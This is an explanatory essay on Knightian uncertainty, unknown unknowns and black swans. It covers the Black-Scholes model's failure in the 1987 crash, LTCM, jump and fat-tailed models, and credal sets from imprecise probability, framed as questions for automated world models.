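# Knightian uncertainty, black swans and imprecise probability in automated world modelling

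## What is the difference between risk and Knightian uncertainty?

Risk is uncertainty for which somebody knows the probability of each possible outcome, or can estimate it well. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty for which nobody can give a probability on good grounds. It is named after the American economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921 while trying to explain where business profits come from. Economists, statisticians and philosophers still disagree about whether the distinction is real. The answer matters because the standard methods for choosing under uncertainty require a probability for every possible outcome, whether an actuary or a computer program applies them.

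### Knight and Keynes

A fair die is symmetrical, so anyone can work out the chance of a six without throwing it. The chance that a warehouse will burn down this year can't be worked out that way, but an insurer can estimate it from records of many similar buildings. If 200 in every 100,000 burn down in a typical year, the insurer can cover the losses by charging each owner about 0.2% of the building's value, plus expenses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has no such symmetry or records to use, because his combination of products and rivals is unique and he will make the decision only once. He can still form an opinion about whether the extension will pay off.

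The die, the fire and the factory are Frank Knight's examples of three kinds of probability judgement in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight called the judgement about the die "a priori" and the one about the fire "statistical". He called the factory owner's judgement an estimate, which differs from the other two in that there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". He proposed reserving "risk" for what people can measure, by calculation or by counting, and "uncertainty" for the rest.

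Knight cared about the distinction because he wanted to explain profit. In one of his examples, a nearly constant share of champagne bottles burst, so the producer treats the breakage as a cost, like wages, and passes it on in the price. Insurance turns fires into a fixed cost in the same way. Competition therefore leaves nobody a profit merely for carrying a measurable risk. On Knight's account, the income specific to entrepreneurs comes from uncertainty that pooling cannot remove.

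Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure a business against the postponement of a coronation with almost no records, and he observed that over many such contracts the premiums covered the losses. He also conceded, in a point later readers seized on, that a businessman does put a rough probability on his own estimate being right, and that in a single isolated decision it makes no difference to his conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable.

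The British economist John Maynard Keynes arrived at a similar distinction from logic. In *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921, he treated probability as a relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it. If evidence *h* justifies a rational belief of degree α in a conclusion *a*, then *a*/*h* = α. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde point out in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* that Keynes held a view that looks odd today, that α generally has no definite numerical value and that two such degrees of belief need not even be comparable as larger, smaller or equal. He also distinguished probability from the "weight" of the evidence, meaning roughly how complete it is. A person may give even odds both on a coin she has tossed ten thousand times and on one she has never seen, although the weight of evidence is much greater for the first coin.

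Keynes's better-known statement is his article *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), a reply to critics of his book on the same subject. He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, that life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and that the weather is only moderately so. He meant things like the prospect of a European war, or the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, about which "We simply do not know". People still have to act, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. According to Keynes, they do this by assuming that the present is a good guide to the future, taking current prices as a correct summary of prospects, and copying one another. Valuations with so little basis, he argued, are liable to change suddenly and violently, which is one way Knightian uncertainty can lead to a market crash.

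### Subjective probability and Ellsberg's urn

On the subjective view, which Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed between the 1920s and the 1950s, a probability is a person's own degree of belief and doesn't need the kind of grounds that Knight and Keynes were looking for. Her choices reveal it. For example, she might choose between a bet that pays $100 if the stock market falls by a fifth next year and one that pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls is red. The number of red balls is then changed until she has no preference between the bets. If that happens at seven, her probability for the fall is 7%.

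Savage's 1954 theory generalises this. Its axioms are consistency conditions on a person's preferences among uncertain options. If her preferences satisfy them, she chooses as if she assigned one probability to each event and one utility (a number for how much she values it) to each outcome, and always took the option with the highest expected utility. She need not have these numbers in mind. Faulkner and colleagues note that subjectivists have sometimes concluded that the distinction between risk and uncertainty then disappears, since every event has a probability. But the axioms require only consistency, so two people can both satisfy them while one puts the probability of the crash at 1% and the other at 20%, and the theory gives an outsider no basis for deciding whom to believe.

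Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) challenged the axioms. Its best-known example, still taught on the experimental economics site EconPort, uses an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A player draws one ball and may choose between bets A and B, then between bets C and D. The probability of drawing a black ball, *p*, can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

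| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | *p* |
| C | red or yellow | 1 − *p* |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

People usually choose A over B and D over C. If they choose the bet they think is likelier to win, the first choice implies that they believe *p* is below 1/3. The second implies that they believe 2/3 exceeds 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above 1/3. No value of *p* fits both preferences, and a value of exactly 1/3 would make them indifferent between the bets in each pair.

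Supposing that she dislikes risk or values money in some unusual way doesn't explain her choices either. Let *u* be the utility of winning minus the utility of losing. A's expected utility exceeds B's by (1/3 − *p*)*u*, and D's exceeds C's by (*p* − 1/3)*u*. One difference is the negative of the other, so they cannot both be positive, whatever *u* is.

In both favoured bets, the player knows her chance of winning. Ellsberg concluded that an observer cannot infer even approximate probabilities from such choices, although the choices are deliberate and follow a simple rule. One rule that fits is to judge each bet by its worst case. Bet B could have no chance of winning and bet C could have only 1/3, so A and D rank higher. Such a rule uses all the probability distributions that the evidence leaves open, which theorists call a credal set, whereas Savage's chooser uses a single distribution.

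Suspicion may explain some of the effect. Players may fear that the experimenter has put too few black balls in the urn when they consider B, and too few yellow ones when they consider C, although nobody can change the contents between the two choices. Comparison may also play a part. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky reported in 1995 that people are averse to the vague bet when they can compare it with a clearer one, but not when they look at it alone. A defender of Savage can also reply that the usual pair of choices is a mistake, like an error in arithmetic. Ellsberg anticipated this reply and claimed that many reasonable people who violate the axioms have no wish to follow them. The usual choices therefore refute the idea that everyone can be described as having a probability for everything, but they don't settle whether everyone ought to have one.

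Knight wrote that a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Many people who face Ellsberg's urn don't bet this way, which is evidence against Knight on this point. The difference between a measurable and an unmeasurable chance affects their choices even in a single draw.

### What Knight meant

Economists have disagreed about what Knight meant ever since his book appeared. In the reading that became standard, a person can assign probabilities under risk but not under uncertainty. That reading made Knight easy to set aside once economic theorists had adopted subjective probability, because a theorist can attribute a subjective probability about anything to anyone.

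LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, called this a misreading. They argued that Knight shared the modern view that people act as if they had subjective probabilities, and that by uncertainty he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse. One cause is moral hazard, where a manager insured against his bad decisions has less reason to make good ones. The other is adverse selection, where the people keenest to buy cover are those who know they are bad risks. Knight's text offers some support for this reading, since he said that businessmen form probabilities and blamed an "obstinate" moral hazard for the refusal of outside companies to insure business judgement.

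Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, thought this was an improvement but still missed the main point. Their example is the market for second-hand cars, a standard case of adverse selection. Sellers know better than buyers which cars are bad, but everybody knows that bad cars exist and agrees on what a bad car is, so the market can fail without Knightian uncertainty. They argue that Knight was concerned with how people work out what the possible outcomes are. People have to do this before they can ask how likely each outcome is, and it takes judgement rather than calculation.

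Knight's wording partly supports both sides. He describes the typical business risk as uninsurable "because unmeasurable and this because unclassifiable". This fits Langlois and Cosgel's reading better than their opponents', since it makes the failure of insurance a consequence of the failure to classify. But the unclassifiable things in his factory example are instances, meaning past cases similar enough to count, and a manufacturer with no comparable cases may still be able to list what could happen to him. Langlois and Cosgel move rather quickly from a lack of comparable cases to an inability to list the possible outcomes. Knight comes closest to describing that inability in an aside, where he allows for occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

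### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and black swans

The newer terms "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" distinguish a missing probability from a missing possibility more clearly than Knight's vocabulary does. A known unknown is a possibility that a model includes but cannot assign a justified probability to. An unknown unknown is a possibility that the modeller has not thought of and the model does not include. Engineers were using both phrases in the 1950s, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made them famous at a press briefing in 2002.

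Faulkner and colleagues have an example that shows how an omission escapes notice. A gambler has only ever seen European roulette, where the wheel has the numbers 1 to 36 and a single zero. She sits down at an American wheel, which has a double zero as well. She is quite aware that she does not know where the ball will land, but 00 is not on her list of places where it might. She gives each of her 37 outcomes a probability of 1/37, and these add up to one, as they should. The true figure is 1/38, and nothing in her sum reveals the missing pocket. (Strictly, Faulkner and colleagues reserve "unknown unknown" for a case where a person is unaware even of the question, and call the double zero an unimagined possibility. For someone building a model, both are things that the model leaves out.)

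The room for such omissions depends on how someone frames the question. Keynes's European war either happens or does not, so a list of two outcomes is complete, though the influences that might cause the war remain obscure. His other example, the position of private wealth-owners in 1970 as seen from 1937, has no such simple list of answers.

The term "black swan" comes from the 2007 book of that name by Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former trader. It means an event with three properties: it lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people explain it afterwards as though it had been predictable. A rare event is not necessarily a black swan. *Radical uncertainty*, a piece on the economist John Kay's website, contrasts low-probability events from the tail of a known distribution with extreme events that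 nobody had imagined. A lottery win is of the first kind, so it is a risk, however small the chance.

Writers disagree about whether black swans are unknown unknowns. Barth and Schreft (2025) equated the two in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a US Federal Reserve paper. They inferred that policy cannot prevent new black swans and should make the financial system resilient instead. The abstract of the journal version still calls for resilience but uses the phrase "unforeseen events" instead. Faulkner and colleagues define a black swan relative to one person at one time, as an event that was possible all along but that the person either never imagined or imagined but wrongly ruled out. The original black swans were of the second kind. Europeans had used the phrase as a byword for the impossible since Roman times, until a Dutch expedition found the birds in Western Australia at the end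 of the seventeenth century.

The relative definition is more useful for market crashes. A fund manager may have heard of one-day falls of 20% but treat them as impossible because her model makes them so improbable. If such a fall ruins her fund and she later explains it as inevitable, it was a black swan to her. The same fall was a known unknown to an options trader who had paid for protection against it for years without being able to say whether its yearly probability was nearer 1% or 10%. To a saver who had never thought about share prices falling that far in a day, it was an unknown unknown, and also a black swan if the damage was severe and the fall seemed inevitable in hindsight. Many unconceived events do little harm, so they are unknown unknowns but not black swans.

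The manager's model already includes the crash in its state space, the list of all possibilities that a model can tell apart, so the manager only has to change the crash's probability. The saver has to add a possibility to the state space before assigning it a probability.

### Why a world model needs an answer

A world model is a formal description of states, actions and dynamics from which someone can compute the consequences of a plan. In an automated world model, AI systems write, extend or learn that description. Computing those consequences by averaging over possible outcomes requires a probability for every branch, and where there are no data, the probability has to come from a guess or a default setting. A 2% based on a century of fire claims then affects the result in exactly the same way as a 2% based on nothing. Suppose a plan gains 1 million dollars in an ordinary year and loses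 50 million in a crash with probability *p*. Its expected gain in millions is (1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 1 − 51*p*, which is positive only while *p* is below about 1.96%. At 1% the plan makes 0.49 million on average, and at 3% it loses 0.53 million. Whether the plan makes or loses money on average therefore depends on where *p* falls within the options trader's range of 1% to 10%, which he could not narrow. A model that kept the whole range would show that the evidence does not decide the matter. Neither a number nor a range helps with an event that is missing from the state space, because the model has no state to attach it to.

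## What does the Black-Scholes model assume, and why does it miss market crashes?

The economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the Black-Scholes model, a method for pricing options, in 1973. It contains a small world model that describes how a share price moves and puts a single probability distribution on the price. Stock market crashes have shown in some detail what happens when that distribution is wrong.

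### Options and hedging

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike. A European option can be exercised only on one date, its maturity. Suppose a share trades at $100 and someone buys a one-year European call with a strike of $100. If the share ends the year at $130, she buys it for $100 and gains $30, minus what she paid for the option. If it ends at $90, she lets the option lapse. A put option gives the right to sell instead, so it pays off when the price falls below the strike.

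An obvious way to price the call is to average its payoff over the possible share prices and discount the result. Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, describe several similar earlier attempts. These formulas required the share's expected return and a discount rate suited to the option's risk, and nobody had a good way of finding either. Sprenkle, who made one of these attempts, tried to estimate the two unknowns in his formula from data but failed.

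Black and Scholes avoided the problem by asking what it would cost to hedge the option. They assumed a known and constant interest rate, a share without dividends, a European option, free trading, unlimited borrowing at the interest rate and no penalty for short selling (selling a borrowed share and buying it back later). Their remaining assumption concerns the share price itself, which follows a continuous random walk with constant volatility. The usual name for this process is geometric Brownian motion:

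d*S* = μ*S* d*t* + σ*S* d*W*

Here *S* is the share price, μ its expected return and σ its volatility, the standard deviation of its annual returns. The term d*W* is a random step, normally distributed with mean zero and variance d*t*. The logarithm of the price after *T* years then has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ√*T*. With a volatility of 20% and 252 trading days a year, one day's standard deviation is 20%/√252, or about 1.26%.

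Continuity means that a price moving from $100 to $90 passes through every price in between. Lewis (2026) describes an odd consequence in *Black-Scholes/Merton is wrong*. Under Brownian motion, an option that comes into force when the share price touches a given level for the second time is worth exactly as much as one that comes into force at the millionth touch, because a path that reaches a level crosses it infinitely often immediately afterwards.

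Someone who has sold a call option loses money when the share rises, so she can protect herself by owning shares. In Black and Scholes's illustration, a share costs $15, an option on it costs $5, and the option gains 50 cents for each dollar the share gains. A trader who buys one share and sells two options has a position worth $5. Her gains and losses cancel when the share price moves slightly, but a $5 move in either direction before she adjusts the position reduces its value to $4.25.

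The trader loses whether the share price rises or falls, because the option's price is a curved function of the share's price. Each loss grows roughly with the square of the move, so adjusting the hedge frequently keeps each one tiny. Under geometric Brownian motion, continual adjustment also makes the total loss predictable, since the sum of the squares of very many tiny moves depends only on the volatility and the time elapsed. The trader can include a predictable loss in the option's price, just as the champagne producer in Knight's example can treat burst bottles as a fixed cost.

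### The equation and the formula

Let *V* be the value of the option. A trader who has sold one option holds ∂*V*/∂*S* shares, a quantity that traders call delta. Over a short time, the value of the option changes by

d*V* = (∂*V*/∂*t*) d*t* + (∂*V*/∂*S*) d*S* + ½σ²*S*² (∂²*V*/∂*S*²) d*t*

where the last term is the effect of the curve. Her shares change in value by (∂*V*/∂*S*) d*S*, which cancels the only random term. The combined position is therefore riskless for that moment and must earn the interest rate *r*. Otherwise speculators could borrow money to set up such positions and make a certain profit. Equating its return with *r* gives

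∂*V*/∂*t* + ½σ²*S*² ∂²*V*/∂*S*² + *rS* ∂*V*/∂*S* − *rV* = 0

The expected return μ appeared only in d*S*, so it has dropped out. Two investors who expect the share to return 2% and 15% a year must still agree on the option's price if they agree on the share's volatility, because both can hedge the option by trading the share at today's market price.

For a call with strike *K*, the solution is

*C* = *S* N(*d*₁) − *K*e^(−*rT*) N(*d*₂)

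*d*₁ = [ln(*S*/*K*) + (*r* + σ²/2)*T*] / (σ√*T*), *d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ√*T*

where N(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. In the example above, *S* and *K* are 100 and *T* is 1. With zero interest and a volatility of 20%, *d*₁ is 0.1 and *d*₂ is −0.1. N(*d*₁) is 0.5398 and N(*d*₂) is 0.4602, so the call costs 100 × (0.5398 − 0.4602), which is $7.97 before rounding the two probabilities. The seller starts by buying 0.54 shares for $53.98, using the $7.97 and borrowing the other $46.02. She buys more shares as the price rises and sells them as it falls.

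A trader pricing an option with the Black-Scholes model can look up every input except the volatility. If she has a range of volatilities rather than one number, she gets a range of prices.

Black-Scholes is a model for pricing options, though people often treat it as a forecast of share prices. It assumes that share prices follow geometric Brownian motion and adds a hedging argument. A crash can therefore discredit the price assumption, the hedging argument or both. Armstrong (2014), in the LessWrong essay *When the uncertainty about the model is higher than the uncertainty in the model*, used the 1987 crash as an example of a failed model, which he called Black-Scholes in the discussion. When readers objected that Black-Scholes prices options, he agreed that he had used the name loosely for the price assumption.

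### The crash of 19 October 1987

On that day the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6%, still the largest one-day decline in history according to Bernhardt and Eckblad's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. The logarithm of the index fell by 0.256. That is about 20 daily standard deviations at an annual volatility of 20%, and about 16 at 25%, which is roughly the level that option prices implied in the months before the crash.

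*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how often such days should occur under a normal distribution (sigma is the symbol for a standard deviation). It was written after the finance chief of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" in August 2007. A loss of five standard deviations should happen on one day in about 14,000 years. For 20 standard deviations, the probability on any day is 2.75 × 10⁻⁸⁹. Armstrong gave 10⁻⁵⁰, which is closer to the figure for 15, but both probabilities are so small that the sensible conclusion is that the distribution was wrong.

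The hedge also failed, because nobody can trade at prices the market skips. If a share closes at $100 and opens at $80, an order to sell it at $90 goes through at $80. The woman who sold the call for $7.97 holds 0.54 shares. On a day when the share moves by one standard deviation, she loses about 1.6 cents because the option's price is curved, and gains about the same because the option has one day less to run. If the price instead drops by 22.6% before she can trade, her shares lose $12.20, while the option she owes becomes only $7.13 cheaper, even if buyers still assume a volatility of 20%. She loses $5.07, more than the passage of time would earn her in 300 ordinary days.

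Black and Scholes argued that hedgers who adjust their positions only now and then face a small remaining risk, which they can diversify away by holding many hedged positions. This follows if shares and the market move together in a continuous random walk, but in a market crash all the positions lose at once.

In October 1987, large investors were trying to do something similar, called portfolio insurance. They imitated a put option by selling index futures as the market fell and buying them back as it rose, instead of buying actual puts. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of a task force that investigated the crash estimates that these schemes covered $60–90 billion in assets. The investors ran their models periodically and traded in batches because constant adjustment took too long and cost too much, according to Carlson's 2007 Federal Reserve paper,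 *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*.

By ten o'clock that Monday, stocks making up 30% of the value of the S&P 500 index had not yet opened. When they did, their prices had jumped down from Friday's close. The exchange reported some trades more than an hour late. Portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of the futures sales that did not come from market-makers. The S&P futures contract fell 29% that day, while the index itself fell about 20%.

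Regulators disagreed about how much this selling contributed to the crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission thought it might have done harm in several ways. The acting head of the futures regulator said that the trading records did not fit the theory of a cascade, in which hedging and falling prices feed each other. Still, the derivation assumes that hedgers' own orders don't affect the share price, which was at least doubtful. Carlson quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article, published a week before the crash, on fears that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

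### Three kinds of fault

A model that misses a crash may have a wrong parameter value, use the wrong family of distributions, or fail to represent the event at all, and each problem needs a different fix.

If only the volatility is wrong, the modeller can raise it. Armstrong suggested something close to this, observing that no reasonable adjustment would make a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ plausible, but that multiplying the standard deviation by seven would turn the crash into a once-in-a-century event. On Dowd and colleagues' figures, a once-in-a-century day is about four standard deviations from the mean, so a factor of five is enough. Readers of Armstrong's essay pointed out that any such factor makes large moves far too common. With a daily standard deviation of 6.3%, the Dow should move by more than 6% on about one day in three, which is nothing like a real stock market.

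The more serious fault is the assumption of a normal distribution, and there was evidence against it before the 1987 crash. On a chart of nearly 95 years of daily changes in the Dow, one reader of Armstrong's essay counted by eye about 28 above 4.5 standard deviations. A normal distribution would produce about one at most. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) tests the assumption more carefully by fitting a normal distribution to 2,013 daily returns on the Dow from 2015 to 2022. Under the fitted curve, the probability of losing more than 10% in a day is 1.46 × 10⁻¹⁷. Measured in logarithms, losses that large occurred twice in March 2020. The normal curve could not accommodate them even though both days were in the data used to fit it.

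The state space of geometric Brownian motion includes a 22.6% fall in one day, though with an extremely small probability. It leaves out the possibility that a third of the market has not opened, and changing the distribution of prices would not add it.

Armstrong's clearest example of an omission is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. They had wrongly treated lithium-7, one of the ingredients, as essentially inert, and their range covered only the uncertainties they had thought about.

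He also cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who noticed in 1847 that women died about twice as often when doctors attended the birth as when only midwives did. Semmelweis inferred that doctors were carrying something from their work on corpses, and had them wash their hands in chlorinated lime. In some months the death rate fell to zero. Most other doctors were unmoved because medical theory couldn't explain the result, even though, unlike Castle Bravo's designers, they had the figures.

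### Fat tails and jumps

The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had been arguing since the 1960s that market prices have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves are much more common than under a normal distribution. He proposed distributions related to Pareto's, in which the probability of a loss larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). If α is 3, a loss twice as large is eight times rarer. Under the normal distribution, going from five to ten standard deviations makes a loss about 4 × 10¹⁶ times rarer, according to Dowd and colleagues' table.

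Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, identified the continuous price path as the critical assumption behind the hedge and derived a formula without it. In his model the price follows geometric Brownian motion between jumps, which arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. Each jump multiplies the price by a random factor. The option's price is a weighted average of Black-Scholes prices, one for each possible number of jumps before maturity.

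Allowing for jumps improves the model, but it means a trader can no longer hedge away all the risk. Naik and Lee, in *General Equilibrium Pricing of Options on the Market Portfolio with Discontinuous Returns*, state that when prices can jump, arbitrage with the asset and a riskless bond does not determine the option's price. Merton avoided this problem by assuming that jumps come from news about single companies, so investors can diversify the risk away. That assumption is reasonable for a failed drug trial but not for a crash. To price options on the whole market, Naik and Lee needed a model of the economy to determine how much compensation investors want for bearing the risk of jumps.

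The modeller also has to supply λ and the size of the jumps. The Dow has fallen by 22.6% or more in a day only once in the roughly 130 years since it began in 1896. If such days arrive at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one in about 5,000 years to one in 23. A modeller can narrow this by fitting a Pareto tail to the more common falls of about 5%, but then has to assume that the same curve continues out to 20%. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* gives an upper limit on the probability instead of an estimate. For a one-day loss above 20%, the limit is about 1 in 2,900 trading days, or once in eleven or twelve years.

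More data might not settle the matter. In *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!*, Lo and Mueller (2010) describe a share-trading strategy that lost about 25% in three days in August 2007, a seven-standard-deviation event by the previous year's volatility. They doubt that a longer history would have helped much, because markets and the economy change, and even an infinite record cannot remove all of the uncertainty. A model that uses the better family of distributions therefore allows for a crash, but the probability of that crash remains uncertain.

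### The volatility smile

After the 1987 crash, traders changed how they priced protection against losses. They can enter an option's market price into the Black-Scholes formula and solve for the volatility that would produce that price, called the implied volatility. In Carlson's data, the implied volatility of the S&P 100 index rose from around 25% to around 150% by the day after the crash.

Under the model's assumptions a share has one volatility, so all options on it should have the same implied volatility. The foreword to a monograph by Jackwerth (2004) reports that after the crash, investors and researchers noticed that implied volatility varied with the strike. This pattern is called the volatility smile, although for share indices it usually looks more like a slope. Suppose the $100 call still costs $7.97, which implies a volatility of 20%, but a one-year put with a strike of $80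 costs $3.53, which implies 30%. At 20% the put would cost only $1.19, so buyers are paying extra for insurance against a large fall.

Jackwerth and Rubinstein (1996) used index option prices to estimate the full probability distribution of future index levels. They found that since the crash, a fall of three standard deviations over a year (about 36%) had been roughly 10 times as probable as under the lognormal assumption, and a fall of four (about 46%) roughly 100 times. These are risk-neutral probabilities, which combine how likely an event is with how much investors value money if it happens. People who dread a crash will overpay for protection, so the figures don't measure how often traders expected one.

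Merton's jumps can reproduce the smile. Andersen and Andreasen note in *Jump Diffusion Processes* that suitable jump parameters generate many different smiles and slopes. This makes the model convenient for matching today's option prices, but it is also a reason not to take a good match as evidence that the jump rate is right.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Merton and Scholes were partners in Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) is the official account. The fund earned about 40% a year in 1995 and 1996. It had $4.8 billion of capital at the end of 1997 and held over $125 billion of assets by August 1998. With leverage above 25 to 1, a 4% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital.

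On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors everywhere sold risky and hard-to-trade assets, and LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month. In September fourteen firms put about $3.6 billion into the fund to prevent a default, in return for 90% ownership.

The Working Group found that the losses greatly exceeded those that conventional risk models, estimated in calmer periods, had suggested were probable. Markets that had seemed nearly unrelated fell together. The models had also assumed that the fund could reduce its positions quickly, but doing so would have made the losses worse. Most of the fund's balance sheet was in government bonds, so the episode doesn't test the option formula. But the fund faced the same problem as hedgers in 1987, on a larger scale and with borrowed money.

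Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, recalls hearing two partners excuse the loss as a "10 sigma" event. He uses Bayes' rule to show that such a loss is instead evidence against the normal distribution. The event has a probability of about 10⁻²³ under a normal distribution, compared with 1 in 203 under a fat-tailed distribution of the same scale. Someone who had been 99.9999% sure of the normal distribution should, after one such loss, put the odds against it at more than 10¹⁴ to 1. The calculation compares only these two distributions, so it rules out the normal one without showing that the fat-tailed one is correct.

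### Do traders rely on the formula?

The Black-Scholes formula has survived despite the model's faults. Haug and Taleb (2011), in *Option traders use (very) sophisticated heuristics, never the Black-Scholes-Merton formula*, argue that traders never depended on the theory. On their account, traders already had an equivalent formula before 1973, and Black, Scholes and Merton only found a new argument for it. Traders had adapted the formula by trial and error, and they still adjust it by changing the standard deviation to allow for fat tails. Taleb adds in *Risk Neutral Option Pricing With Neither Dynamic Hedging nor Complete Markets* that continual hedging isn't needed to remove the share's expected return from the option price. Owning a call and having sold a put with the same strike and maturity is equivalent to owning the share and owing the strike price, whatever the distribution of the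 share price, and this is enough to fix the mean that a pricing distribution must have.

Ayache (2011) argues that if traders took the Black-Scholes theory seriously, there should be no market for options, since anyone could manufacture one by trading the underlying share.

Paul Wilmott's *Science in Finance IX* replied to an earlier version of Haug and Taleb's criticism. Wilmott, a mathematician who had been a partner in a fund that traded options, readily accepted that the formula was older than 1973 and agreed that its assumptions are poor. But he thought that traders who vary the volatility by strike price are still using Black-Scholes, and that most of the elaborate replacements are less stable and harder to understand. He wrote that hedging errors can be large on one option but average out over thousands.

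That last argument works when errors are largely independent, but in a crash they are not. Wilmott allowed for this at his fund: he used normal distributions to price options, but managed the risk of extreme losses with worst-case scenarios, so he did not need a probability for the crash.

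## How can a model leave some probabilities open and still guide a choice?

Wilmott's worst-case scenarios did not use the fact that crashes are rare. Theories of imprecise probability fall between a worst case and a full probability distribution. A modeller states the probabilities she can justify, sets limits on others where she can, and then calculates with every distribution that fits these statements.

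### Credal sets

Suppose an investor can sell one year's insurance against a fall in the stock market. Her model has three states: a calm year, an ordinary fall and a crash. Records show that among years without a crash, nine in ten are calm and one in ten brings an ordinary fall. She has no good grounds for any particular probability *p* of a crash, but she is prepared to say that it is at most 5%, a limit she might have taken from historical data. For each *p*, her probabilities are

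P(calm) = 0.9(1 − *p*), P(fall) = 0.1(1 − *p*), P(crash) = *p*

Her credal set consists of one such distribution for every *p* between 0 and 0.05. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee in which each member holds one precise distribution. The investor doesn't say how likely each member is to be right. If she did, she could average their distributions and get a single number for *p*.

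The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the credal set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. For the crash, they are 0 and 0.05, and for a calm year, they are 0.855 and 0.9. The lower probability of an event is one minus the upper probability of its opposite, so the lower probability of no crash that year is 0.95.

These intervals are a convenient summary, but they lose information. Taken separately, they would allow probabilities of 0.9 for a calm year, 0.095 for an ordinary fall and 0.005 for a crash. No distribution in the credal set has those probabilities, because they would make calm years more than nine times as common as ordinary falls, which contradicts the records.

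A payoff *f* that depends on the state has a lower expectation *L*(*f*) and an upper expectation *U*(*f*):

*L*(*f*) = min E_P(*f*), *U*(*f*) = max E_P(*f*), over all distributions P in the credal set

The investor can sell the insurance without a hedge, sell it with a hedge, or abstain. Without a hedge, she gains 1 million dollars in a calm year, loses 2 million in an ordinary fall and loses 50 million in a crash. The hedge costs 0.3 million and reduces her total loss in a crash to 5 million. The payoffs below are in millions of dollars, and she cares equally about each dollar.

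| Option | Calm | Fall | Crash | Expectation | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell unhedged | 1 | −2 | −50 | 0.7 − 50.7*p* | −1.835 | 0.70 |
| Sell hedged | 0.7 | −2.3 | −5 | 0.4 − 5.4*p* | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a year without a crash, selling unhedged earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average. Its overall expectation is therefore 0.7(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, which simplifies to the expression in the table. Each option's expectation is linear in *p*, so its smallest and largest values lie at the ends of the range, and the investor needs only two calculations per option. Troffaes (2018) notes in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that with finitely many states and judgements, finding a lower expectation is a linear programming problem, which computers solve routinely.

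A credal set can also arise from exact probabilities. Suppose a modeller knows that each of two markets has a 5% chance of crashing this year, but not how the crashes are connected. For any two events A and B,

max{0, P(A) + P(B) − 1} ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min{P(A), P(B)}

so the probability that both markets crash is anywhere from 0 to 5%. If they were independent it would be 0.25%, so assuming independence could make joint losses like Long-Term Capital Management's look twenty times too rare.

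### Buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* is the standard work on the subject, interpreted lower and upper expectations as prices. The lower expectation is the highest price a person would pay for an uncertain payoff, and the upper expectation is the lowest at which she would sell it. De Finetti had assumed that the two prices are equal. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) points out that this assumes a person is willing either to buy or to sell at almost any price, however little she knows.

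Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the market crashes. Our investor would pay nothing for it and would sell it for $5 or more. At $2 she would neither buy nor sell. Someone who put the probability of a crash at 1% would sell the ticket for $2, and someone who put it at 3% would buy it at that price.

She can also refuse both sides of the insurance contract, because the lower expectation is negative for both the buyer and the unhedged seller. The buyer's payoffs are −1, 2 and 50, so his expectation is −0.7 + 50.7*p*, which runs from −0.7 to 1.835. With a single value of *p*, the two expectations would add up to zero, and at least one side would look acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this result against precise probabilities, because a person who has truly suspended judgement should be able to decline both sides of a bet.

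Her prices must still be consistent with one another. If she would pay $60 for the crash ticket and $60 for a ticket that pays $100 when there is no crash, she would spend $120 to receive exactly $100. Walley calls this a sure loss, and no probability distribution is compatible with such prices. A milder fault occurs when one of her stated prices is lower than her other prices imply. Suppose she would pay $20 for a ticket on a crash and $30 for a ticket on an ordinary fall, but only $40 for one ticket covering both. The two separate tickets give her the same payoff for $50, so she ought to be willing to pay $50 for the combined one. The linear program finds such gaps and raises the stated price to the implied one.

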